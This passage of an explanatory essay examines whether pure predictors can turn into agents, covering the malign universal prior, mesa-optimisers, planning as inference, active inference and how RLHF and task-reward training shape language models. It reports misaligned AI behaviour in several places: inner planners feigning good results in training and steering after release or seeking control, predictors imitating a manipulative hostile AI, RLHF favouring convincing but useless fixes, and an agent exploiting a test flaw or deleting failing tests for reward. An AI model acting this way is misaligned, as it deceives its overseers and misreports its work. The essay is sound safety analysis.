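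Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings' explanation were the simplest, we should believe it ourselves and conclude that a demon has fed us false experiences all our lives. Wyeth had once defended the prior with a similar argument, that if good reasoning leads us to think we may be living in somebody's simulation, a predictor that takes the possibility seriously is correct rather than under attack.

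He partly changed his mind after noticing that hypotheses in Solomonoff induction don't start from the fact that the data reach a predictor, which must itself be part of the world it predicts. The inside of a star is therefore as likely a source of the data as a camera wired to a computer, unless the program includes extra bits to favor the camera. People already assume that they are living observers, so the beings' explanation has less of an advantage in human reasoning than in Solomonoff induction.

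### Reasons not to bother

The beings would also have to want to do this. Cohen and Hutter call the scheme impractical and its benefit extremely abstract. The beings never learn whether any predictor followed their output, or even whether any predictor exists. To continue, they would have to not worry about whether the effort is futile or how many resources it uses.

The beings also can't observe what their program prints. Cohen argued in the debate that every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on has an equally short counterpart that prints a 0, so the beings can't know how to write the message they intend. Christiano thought a guess would be enough. Programs that reverse the message print nonsense and are eliminated, while those that match the guess remain, so having to choose between two codes is a disadvantage of only one bit. Xu adds that the beings could use many channels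 at once. This seems the better argument, since the prior contains a program for every way of reading the world and only one of them has to work.

Another doubt is that civilisations would want different things, so their lies might cancel out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple world could dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred worlds had equal influence, each could try to sway the decision with a probability of 1%, which is equivalent to making a program only about seven bits longer. The worlds would then share the influence instead of wasting it by competing.

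The beings' program must also specify, at least roughly, when they intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. Only about a million bit strings are shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million moments can have descriptions that short. Wyeth infers that interventions must eventually become rare, and that a predictor that keeps observing normal events should gradually stop expecting interventions. But he concedes that "eventually" could mean many years and that the expectation would be strongest around important decisions.

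The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the beings can't work out what users of Solomonoff induction will do, even though they can influence its prior. The beings live in a world that a computer can run, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so they can simulate only people who use a practical substitute. They can't influence the substitute, because it would favour fast programs to give its users predictions in a reasonable time, and the beings' program is extremely slow.

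A commenter replied that people often influence a process without being able to simulate it. For example, an expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess which signals the officials will trust and present advice accordingly. This shows that rough knowledge can be enough to steer a process, but not that the beings could have even rough knowledge of a particular decision in a universe they have never observed. Another commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* thought the hypothetical itself was confused, since everything depends on how anyone got access to a prior that no computer can calculate.

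### Penalties for time, and predictors that a computer could run

Solomonoff's weights ignore how long a program takes to run. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that they give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. In Xu's version of this "speed prior", each doubling of a program's running time counts as one extra bit of length. If the beings' program takes 2⁶⁰ times as many steps as the honest one, its penalty is 60 bits greater, so a 50-bit lead becomes a 10-bit deficit.

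A large gap in running time is plausible because the beings have to evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes before they can print anything useful. The honest program is also slow, since it simulates our universe from the start. Under a strong penalty on running time, both would probably be outweighed by programs that use shortcuts instead of simulating physics, much as a doctor predicts the course of an illness without tracking molecules.

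Xu reports a counterargument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A quick way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a network that solves it and then use that network. Requiring the network itself to be fast could lengthen the search enough to increase the total time. A program can therefore be fast overall and still contain a part that does unnecessary work, which could include planning. Limiting total time heavily penalizes simulating a whole universe, but it doesn't rule out a compact planner that predicts efficiently.

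A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. It still guarantees a bound on total error relative to the best program within those limits. Another commenter replied that the limits would exclude the real laws of physics, because our universe takes far too long to simulate. The method would work only by finding a shortcut, possibly a smaller general predictor with its own goals. The guarantee would not prevent such a planner from waiting arbitrarily long before making a false prediction.

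One review of Xu's post argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's formula. According to the review, any predictor is at risk if it prefers simple explanations of its own observations and reasons well enough to estimate what civilisations in other universes would do. Such a predictor could reason about another universe in general terms, as economists reason about markets, without having to run that universe, and conclude that somebody there is probably simulating the predictor. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also considers the formula inessential.

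Designers might be able to change the second condition. A physical predictor could start out knowing that it is a machine people built and connected to a certain camera. The honest explanation would then get the same location discount as the beings, and running their world would only add complexity. The reviewer agrees that a robust defence probably has to remove this condition, but nobody has shown how to give a trained network this knowledge at the start and ensure that the network keeps it.

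Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure whether the question matters for real systems. The argument is most useful as a counterexample. It shows that even when a predictor applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a prior that nobody designed to favour any outcome, its answers can in principle serve somebody's purpose. It is little help in estimating how often this would happen to a machine with limited computing power, because the most important quantities are differences in program length that no one can measure.

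### A planner inside a trained network

Developers adjust a network's parameters until it predicts well, rather than listing programs and weighing them as Solomonoff induction does, so the result depends on which networks the training process finds. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post described the malign prior as a special case of the broader worry that a powerful search for good predictors may settle on one that is itself an optimiser. The commenter added that this couldn't happen if the search already used its computing power as efficiently as possible, because a planner then couldn't predict better than its rivals. Real training methods are far less efficient than that.

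*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, set out the standard version of the broader worry and called such inner optimisers "mesa-optimisers". Training selects a network for its results, so the network's internal objective can differ from the one its developers scored, as long as both lead to good results during training. An inner optimiser that understood it was in training might even produce good results to keep its objective from being changed.

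The usual explanation for why a network that only predicts would contain a planner is that prediction takes computation and a network has a limited amount. Suppose a network forecasts hospital admissions and can use ten units of computation on each forecast. Modelling the spread of flu takes six units and reduces its expected error by 0.05. Modelling the weather takes five units and reduces the error by 0.04, and modelling road traffic takes five and reduces it by 0.03. Flu is the most useful single topic, but modelling it leaves too little computation for either of the others. Weather and traffic together reduce the error by 0.07, so they are the better choice. To find that combination, the network has to compare combinations of steps by their results, which is a small planning problem.

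Cohen and Hutter trace an argument of this kind to Yudkowsky in 2008. His claim that an AI needs goals to decide how to think came up in the dispute over tool AI. In a predictor, that goal would be an accurate prediction. According to the argument, most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the network that directs attention would notice this and try to take control.

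Writers on LessWrong, an online forum, have extended the argument to a network that learns only from fixed records. They argue that by the time such a network is very capable, training has shaped thousands of its small decisions to serve accuracy. If it then gains a new ability, such as interfering with its own hardware to get more computing power, its habits would naturally generalise to using that ability for accuracy too. A predictor that reasons about almost everything would also know that people read its answers after release.

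The main objection in the same discussions was that the scenario starts with an advanced planner in a box that is asked to predict, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. If part of the network distorts a forecast to make later ones easier, it loses accuracy now and gains nothing later, because the records are fixed. Forecasting 0.98 for one of the 1,000 banks described earlier would add only 0.00046 to the network's average loss, but nothing in the training offsets that penalty, so each adjustment pushes the network away from such distortions.

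A planner would escape the penalty if it predicted honestly until it recognised that people were using its answers, and only then started to steer. Its training score would be the same as an honest predictor's. The objectors replied that training changes a network gradually, so a perfect planner would have to develop from imperfect ones that sometimes mistook training for real use and lost accuracy. They also replied that the training score is equally consistent with a network that predicts well in training but, on release, crashes or displays a picture of a paperclip. Nobody expects those networks, so expecting the one that steers requires a further argument.

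The comparison with a crash is not quite fair. Training could favor the ability to plan because it might improve a network's predictions, whereas the ability to crash on release does nothing for them. But training rewards planning about computation, such as choosing between a flu model and a weather model. The argument still lacks a step from such choices to choosing between states of the world.

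### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter deny that an inner planner would take this step. Their paper is about imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. This argument is weak when applied to a general predictor that is supposed to know more than any person. Their reply about the inner planner applies more widely, because it depends on how such a planner would learn and hardly at all on what the system predicts.

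A planner needs a model of what its actions do. In the hospital example, an action is a choice such as "run the weather model next". Cohen and Hutter compare two models that the planner might have. In model N, the choice affects only the rest of the computation and, through it, the accuracy of the forecast. In model M, the computation runs on a machine on Earth, so the choice could also affect people, power supplies and other computers.

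Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Engineers design computers to keep ordinary calculations from affecting their surroundings, so none of the planner's choices has ever had a visible outside effect before the forecast was finished. Anything that happens after the forecast is irrelevant to a planner whose goal is to make that forecast accurate. Model N is simpler, so by Occam's razor the planner should adopt it. It would then have no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world, so it would be unlikely to find one.

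Cohen and Hutter argue that a good predictor doesn't get model M automatically from what it already knows about Earth and its computers. They say both models contain the same knowledge of the outside world and differ only in how they connect the planner's choices to it. A description of Earth includes the choices that a certain computer actually makes, but to compare options, the planner must also know what would follow from choices it doesn't make. In the notation of interventions, it needs both do(run the weather model) and do(run the flu model), and at most one of these will match what the computer does next. Model M therefore has to single out one machine on Earth and specify how each possible choice would change its state, while in model N the choice is just one variable in a small calculation.

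The reply identifies a real gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Even if most goals benefit from control, it doesn't follow that a planner would know it could have any. The strength of the reply depends on how much longer model M would be than model N, which Cohen and Hutter don't estimate. The Brier loss on a single forecast lies between 0 and 1, so even complete control of the world could reduce it by at most 1. If model M were 50 bits longer, the planner would give it a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, and the expected gain would be negligible. If it were only ten bits longer, the probability would be about one in a thousand and the expected gain could be as large as 0.001, which might be enough to change the planner's choice between computations of nearly equal value. A network trained on many descriptions of how people train and use networks might need few extra bits to recognise itself in one of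 them.

Their reasoning also applies most directly to a planner that wants the current forecast to be accurate. A planner that cared about events outside the computer would need something like model M from the beginning. That would make it more complicated than an honest predictor but no more accurate in training, which is a reason to expect training to produce it less often. Bengio and colleagues rely on a related claim, that predictors with coordinated hidden goals are rare. But this kind of simplicity is a property of descriptions, and gradient training might not follow it closely. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training could produce such a planner by some other route and then be unable to distinguish it from an honest predictor.

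Developers can preserve or break the premise that the network's past choices had no visible outside effects. The premise holds if the network learns from an archive and nobody uses its answers until training ends. If developers retrain the network on records that its own forecasts have changed, the new data shows outside effects of some of its earlier choices. Model M would then explain something that model N couldn't. If the developers also kept whichever version performed best after release, a planner that used model M could have an advantage over one that didn't.

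## Asking a predictor which action will succeed

People can get plans from a predictor even if it doesn't contain a planner. They can ask which action somebody probably took, given that it led to success, and then take that action themselves. Researchers call this planning as inference.

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon. It arrives on time with probability 0.9 if he goes by bicycle, 0.6 by van and 0.3 by train. If past couriers used all three equally often, 60% of their parcels arrived on time, and Bayes' rule gives

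P(bicycle | on time) = P(on time | bicycle) × P(bicycle) / P(on time) = 0.9 × ⅓ / 0.6 = 0.5

The same calculation gives 0.33 for the van and 0.17 for the train. A program that chooses at random with these probabilities delivers 70% of parcels on time, and one that always takes the most probable option delivers 90%.

A longer task needs a loop around the predictor:

1. The program gives the predictor a record of everything so far and adds that the task ended in success.
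2. The predictor reports how probable each next action is.
3. The program carries out a likely one.
4. It adds the action and its result to the record and starts again.

This loop is a simple scaffold, and its goal comes from the user's definition of success. If roadworks slowed the bicycles and the predictor received this information, the program would switch to the van. The whole system is therefore an agent, even though the predictor only outputs probabilities.

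### Rewards written as probabilities

Most tasks have a range of better and worse results, which can be scored, rather than just success and failure. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), Sergey Levine explains how to turn such scores into probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls his review a key reference for the approach.

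The method adds a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", to each step. The answer is yes with probability *e*ʳ, where *r* is the step's reward, which is zero at best and otherwise negative. The calculation then assumes that every step was optimal and works out what probably happened. Each possible course of events gets a probability proportional to

P(these events under the usual dynamics) × *e*^(total reward)

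If two routes involve no chance and have total rewards of −1 and −3, the better route is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other. Levine shows that when each action has only one possible result, this inference is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes the bonus negligible and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning.

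The same calculation can therefore count as inference or as the pursuit of reward, so the fact that a system performs inference does not prove that it has no goals. But the inference does not supply the reward. If the designer swapped the rewards for the two routes, the same inference would favour the other route.

### Acting by predicting a high score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that acted by conditioning on a high return, meaning the total reward still to come. The researchers trained a network of the type used in language models on fixed records of games and simulated robots. Each step in a record included the return, the situation and the action taken, and the network learned to predict the action. To make the system act, the researchers entered a high return, carried out the predicted action, subtracted any resulting reward from the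 return, and had the network predict the next action.

In one demonstration, the records contained only random walks on a graph, and each step lost one point until the walk reached its destination. When asked for the highest possible return, the network produced shortest paths, although none of the recorded walks was an attempt to find one.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the system averaged 267 on the Atari game Breakout, over three runs that varied widely. It had trained on 1% of another program's recorded experience. The same kind of network averaged 139 when trained to imitate the records without using returns. On another game, Qbert, the system scored 15, about the same as the imitator and far below the 104 of a standard reinforcement learning method. Chen and colleagues also found that, with plentiful data, imitating only the best part of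 the records worked about as well as their system, which suggests that much of its skill came from picking out good examples.

The network trained only on fixed records, so it became part of an agent only when someone entered a target and connected its answers to a game.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trajectory stitching, which means combining parts of different records, the method's central limitation. Suppose one record goes from A to B and then fails, while another goes from C through B to success. A person who had read both would go from A to B and then continue as the successful player did. But no successful record starts at A, so the data don't show what successful players did there.

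### Mistaking luck for skill

Conditioning on success can also lead to bad choices when data are plentiful. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game in which one option always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5. If the recorded players chose each option equally often, a third of those who received exactly 1 had gambled. A system that conditions on receiving 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, for an average payoff of ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17. More data cannot help, because the prediction about the recorded players is already correct.

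Levine's method has a similar weakness. Suppose a safe option has a reward of −1 and a risky one has a reward of either 0 or −10, with equal probability. Their probabilities of being "optimal" are 0.37 and 0.50, so the method favours the risky option even though its average reward is −5. Levine explains that assuming success changes the probabilities of chance events as well as actions, as if the system could influence both. His correction keeps the probabilities of chance events fixed and changes only those of the actions. The options then get weights of *e*⁻¹ and *e*⁻⁵, and the system chooses the safe one 98% of the time.

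Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of conditioning reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that someone achieved it reveals nothing extra about how chance events turned out. Their method groups records by the behaviour they show and conditions on each group's average return. In a version of Connect Four with a partly random opponent, this raised the system's best performance from 0.80 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that such groups can still contain information about chance events that the system cannot reproduce.

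### A treatment that looks better than it is

Conditioning can also mislead when something affects both the action and the result. Consider invented records for 200 patients with the same disease.

| Cases | Treated | Treated who recovered | Untreated | Untreated who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Severe | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

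Of the 139 patients who recovered, 80 had received the treatment, so a planner that conditions on recovery will choose treatment with probability 80/139, or about 0.58. Yet mild and severe cases both do worse with the treatment. The treatment looks good overall because doctors gave it mostly to mild cases, which usually recover anyway.

The planner needs the probability of recovery if somebody sets the treatment from outside. Assuming that severity is the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery, this calculation weights each group by its share of all patients:

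P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65

P(recovery | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

For every 200 patients, treating everyone would produce 130 recoveries and treating no one would produce 145.

Telling the planner how severe each case is does not fully solve the problem. Of the 91 mild patients who recovered, 72 had received the treatment, so the planner would still choose it for a mild case with probability 0.79. That figure mostly reflects how often doctors treated mild cases, which enters Bayes' rule through P(action). A careful user would instead ask for the probability of recovery with treatment (0.90) and without it (0.95), and choose the option with the higher probability.

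### When a system treats its own actions as evidence

A predictor that has learned everything in its records can still make mistakes once its outputs become actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A predictor correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

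Now suppose the predictor chooses the box. It has no information about the prize, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, when the correct probability is one half. It should instead treat the choice as an intervention, do(box 1), and update its beliefs about where the prize is only after opening the box.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a system that learned from this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If the system counts its own choice as evidence, that choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. The odds therefore double, so the system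 becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it plays it and loses.

In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the system that conditioned on its own choices ended up mostly playing a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three. A text predictor can make a similar mistake if it guesses a fact and then treats its guess as established.

Correct behaviour is hard to learn from recordings alone. Ortega and colleagues' training method requires an expert who can say, at every step, what the right action would have been. Recordings that leave out what the expert knew cannot provide these answers, and more recordings of the same kind would leave out the same information.

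*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related mistake about future actions. In its example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, one in eight plays three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with hearts and wins. A predictor trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time. If it started with diamonds, the same conditioning would make it play diamonds twice more and win. It favors hearts because the players in its data who started with diamonds usually didn't play diamonds in both remaining rounds.

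These failures offer proponents of nonagentic AI some reassurance, because they show that a good predictor does not automatically make a good agent. But Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the predictor on its own actions removes both kinds of mistake and leads, in the limit, to the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions. In the card game, the system opens with diamonds a third of the time at first, half the time after one round of retraining, two thirds after two, and four fifths after three.

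Each round of this retraining is ordinary prediction from existing records. The system improves because every round conditions on success, so its successful actions make up a growing share of the records for the next round. A developer who wants a predictor to remain a poor agent has good reason to keep the predictor's actions out of its training data.

### What passive data can teach about causes

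The hospital calculation used the records but also assumed that the doctors knew how severe each case was before they chose a treatment. If they had instead assigned the treatment by coin toss and measured severity a week later, the same table would mean that the treatment had made most cases mild. Treating everyone would then produce an 80% recovery rate, compared with 59% for treating no one, so the right decision would be reversed.

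This is Pearl's limit on passive data, and collecting more records of the same kind would not remove it. Some people conclude that a general intelligence must run its own experiments, which would make it much more like an agent than an oracle.

That conclusion is too quick, because background knowledge can supply the missing assumption. Someone might know, for example, that the hospital recorded severity at admission. A predictor that learns from text also learns from other people's experiments. If a medical journal reports a trial in which researchers assigned a drug by tossing a coin, a predictor that reads the report learns the result of an intervention. Its data are passive in the sense that it didn't choose them, but they include the results of experiments as well as passive observations.

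Text contains results only from experiments that people have run and written up, and the reports can be selective or wrong. For a new drug, the predictor would have to extrapolate from earlier drugs using a theory of how they work.

### Why agents need world models but world models don't need goals

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any system that performs well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the environment, including classification and other prediction tasks. A predictor that stayed accurate across that range of changes would therefore need a causal model, just as an agent would.

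The proof recovers the model from the system's choices. Suppose one treatment cures 40% of all patients, while another works only for people with a certain gene. An experimenter varies the share of patients who carry the gene and notes the share at which the system switches to the gene-specific treatment. If it switches at 50%, it acts as though that treatment cures 80% of carriers, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it switches at 60%, the implied cure rate is about 67%. Repeating this for other interventions recovers the rest of the model.

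Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for systems that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose a system can achieve goals with up to *n* sub-goals, and its probability of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If an action leads to a certain result with probability *P*, then the system's choices reveal *P* with an error of at most

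√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the system is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent at goals with 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have a fairly accurate model if it can make progress on very long tasks. This result does not extend to systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such a system's choices don't determine a useful model of its environment.

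These theorems show that capable agents need world models, but not that a system with a world model has goals. Richens and colleagues point out that a planner uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, whereas their method uses a policy and a goal to recover the world model. Both methods need someone to supply the goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any given measure of success. A doctor could use such a model to cure patients and a poisoner could use the same one to harm them, so having the model does not determine which a system would do.

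The theorems still give critics some support. If every capable agent needs an accurate world model, a developer who builds an excellent predictor has already built much of an agent, and someone else could complete it by adding a goal and a short loop.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise, is the hardest case for the claim that inference has no goals. Douglas and colleagues note that researchers can treat it as another formulation of planning as inference. Instead of using a separate reward, designers write preferences in as prior beliefs, and the system acts to make those beliefs true.

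The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out how this works. The system has a model that predicts what it will observe if it acts in a certain way. It also has a goal distribution, *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it is meant to receive. The surprise of an observation *x* is −ln *g*(*x*). The system chooses a course of action with a low value of

expected surprise under *g* − expected information from the observations

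Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution *g* is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* gives warmth a probability of 0.99 and cold 0.01. If the creature puts on a coat, it will be warm with probability 0.95, and its expected surprise is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.24. Without a coat, it will be warm with probability 0.20, and its expected surprise is about 3.69. If both choices provide the same information, the creature puts on the coat, so a calculation that contains only probabilities leads it to act to stay warm.

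Proponents of nonagentic AI can reply that the goal came from the prior. Whoever chose 0.99 and 0.01 gave the creature a preference for warmth. Lionel Levine shows that any bounded utility function over observations can be written as a goal distribution *g*, where ln *g* equals the utility up to a constant. On that scale, warmth is worth ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 more than cold. Active inference therefore shows that designers can express a goal as a probability, but not that inference produced the goal.

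Some of the theory's supporters describe it similarly. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats preferences as the logarithms of prior probabilities over observations and keeps them separate from beliefs about the world. It also reports that theorists disagree about whether this separation is necessary or whether a single kind of expectation can represent both preferences and beliefs.

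Evidence can help distinguish a forecast from a preference. Suppose the creature loses its coat and spends a month in the snow. An honest forecaster who had given warmth a probability of 0.99 would soon expect cold. In Lionel Levine's version, the creature would also update its beliefs about its surroundings, but *g* would stay at 0.99 and the creature would keep trying to get warm. A probability functions as a preference if it stays fixed whatever the evidence while the system works to make the predicted outcome happen. The core argument for nonagentic AI excludes such priors by assuming that the prior does not rank outcomes, which is why Scientist AI requires a neutral prior.

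But a neutral prior is not enough if the system still chooses actions to reduce its expected surprise. Lionel Levine writes that if the system's own predictions replaced the goal distribution, the system would seek out the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. The forecaster in the bank example does something similar when choosing between its two accurate forecasts. Its expected surprise is 0.10 if it announces a 98% chance of a run and 0.61 if it announces 30%, so it announces 98%. Nobody gave it a prior that favours bank runs. Its goal comes from the rule for choosing what to announce, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

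## Language models: text predictors turned into agents

Language models are the largest test so far of whether a predictor can become an agent. Each one first learns to predict text from an archive it cannot change. Developers then train it further and connect it to tools, and many of the resulting products are plainly agents. Because this happens in stages, we can ask what each stage rewards.

### The network and its characters

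Pretraining breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains a network to give a probability for every possible next token. The network's loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. To write text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Good prediction depends on working out who is writing. Suppose 10% of the chess games in an archive are between masters, who find a certain difficult move 80% of the time, and the rest are between beginners, who find it 5% of the time. If nothing earlier in a game shows who is playing, a perfect predictor gives the move a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that the players are masters, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. Even if the network can work out that the move wins, it is scored on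 how well it predicts what these players will do.

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus generalized from this, comparing the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. Just as the same physics applies to a person, that person's enemy and a rock, the same network can continue a story about a smuggler and then play the guard who catches him. Janus called the network a simulator and argued that a good predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, earlier writers had sorted possible AI systems into agents, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions, but Janus thought language models were none of these.

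Janus also argued that the network would not adopt its characters' goals, because during pretraining it never writes the text it goes on to read, so training gives it no direct incentive to control its prompt. If stories about ambitious villains usually end in failure, the network will write that the villain fails, an ending that an agent on the villain's side would try to avoid.

This argument about what pretraining rewards is sound, but it assumes that the network learned what its training rewarded, so it doesn't rule out a hidden planner. It is also less reassuring about products than about freshly pretrained networks, known as base models. A base model might continue one document as a poet and the next as a fraudster, but a company that sells an assistant has its model play the same character in every conversation. If that character pursues a goal and has tools, it matters little to the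 people affected that the goal belongs to the character rather than to the network.

### Predicting research that nobody has done

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, proposed using a language model only to predict what people would write. They thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because prediction is a simple objective. A user could give the model a document in which a researcher starts a project, then ask it to predict what the researcher has written a year later. Their main example was AI safety research.

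The user can only specify things that might appear in the model's data. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collects training text to a camera. A user can tell the model that the camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there, since a thief might have put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, when they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second output was a prediction of a report in which ARC claims success, and such a report might not contain the best solution the model could produce.

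They worried most that the model would predict text written by another AI. GPT-3.5 once ended a bland article about the future of AI with a statement that an AI had written it. Asking for better work makes the model more likely to predict an AI's writing, because very good work can be a sign of an AI author. For example, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong chess game was two exceptional people in 1990, but a computer by 2022.

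Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.001 to the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and would publish whatever document the user asks for, altered to manipulate its readers. If the user asks for a paper that human researchers would otherwise write with probability 0.5, the probability of a hostile author is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002

If the user asks for a breakthrough that people would produce with a probability of only one in 100,000, it is

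0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99

The predictor would then write what it expects a hostile AI to write. That AI doesn't have to exist, and the predictor doesn't have to match its intelligence, because even a rough imitation of a manipulative paper could manipulate people. As in Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction, correct inference leads to an answer that serves an agent's purpose, but this version doesn't depend on other universes.

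Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, each with a drawback. The user could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, but this would not rule out a hostile AI that already exists and has faked the evidence. Training only on old text would make such an AI less likely, but it would waste a lot of data. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the archive, hoping that the model learns never to predict an AI author. But they would probably miss some, and a hostile AI could get people to write on its behalf.

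A user could also split the breakthrough into many modest questions that people might plausibly answer. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of coming from a hostile author, the user should expect about one such answer in every 1/*p*. Feeding each answer into the next question would bring back the original problem, because a year's research appearing overnight is itself improbable. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this method can safely produce only what a group of very capable people could achieve in ideal conditions over perhaps five years.

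The model might also recognise earlier parts of a text as its own and start predicting itself. Whatever it writes is then what it would have written, so every forecast is a fixed point and accuracy no longer limits its output. Or it might infer that its data may come from a simulation run by a hostile AI. To prevent this, Hubinger and colleagues want the model to assume that its data come from one particular physical process, much like the proposed defence against the malign prior.

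All these dangers require the model to take the user's description literally, and GPT-3.5 apparently did not. When the researchers asked it for documents from the future, it wrote as if in the present, and they tentatively concluded that it treated text about the future as fiction. A model that answers a request for a breakthrough with fiction is useless but fairly harmless, so the risk should grow as predictors improve. Scientist AI's designers hope to avoid the problem by labelling training text so that the model can distinguish what is true from what somebody wrote.

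### How developers turned prediction into action

Companies mostly trained their models to complete tasks, since customers pay more readily for finished work than for predictions about documents. A base model, which hasn't had this training, might respond to a request to fix a program that fails its tests by writing a reply from another user with the same problem, because such replies are common on internet forums.

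Instruction tuning trains the model on example conversations in which a helpful reply follows each request. The model is still predicting fixed text under the logarithmic score, so nothing it writes can affect that score. People considered the effects of the replies and chose useful ones as examples, so the model learns to predict a character who gives useful replies. But the training has not rewarded the model for the effects of its own replies.

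This changes with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model now writes its own replies and people say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict these judgements, and training makes replies with high predicted ratings more common. The reward therefore depends on the effect a reply would have on a reader. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible result of the training is

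new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × *e*^(rating/*β*)

where a larger *β* means a stronger penalty. Suppose the model admits that it has not found the fault 90% of the time and offers a convincing but useless fix 10% of the time. Raters who don't run the program give the admission a 1 and the false fix a 3. With *β* = 1, the model will offer the false fix 45% of the time. With *β* = 0.5, it will do so 86% of the time.

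The factor *e*^(rating/*β*) takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, as in Sergey Levine's treatment of rewards. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues thought RLHF might only select part of what the original model already predicted, though they did not rule out that it produces something that is no longer a predictor. The choice between these descriptions matters less for agency than it seems, because even if the new model is exactly the old one conditioned on a high rating, training has selected its replies for their effect on a rater.

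Reinforcement learning on task success replaces the rater with a check on the result. The model edits the program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, and it gets a reward if the tests pass. A useless fix now gets no reward, but the model might get the full reward by deleting the failing test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a flaw in its testing interface, used it to copy the original and received a high reward.

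If the tests pass after forty steps, training tends to make all forty more likely, including those that were useful only because they made a later step possible. Janus's reason for expecting the model to have no interest in the prompt doesn't hold here, because the model's own actions determine much of what it reads next, and its reward depends on the results of those actions. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in RLHF, because a reply's opening words affect the rest of the reply and the rating covers the whole reply.

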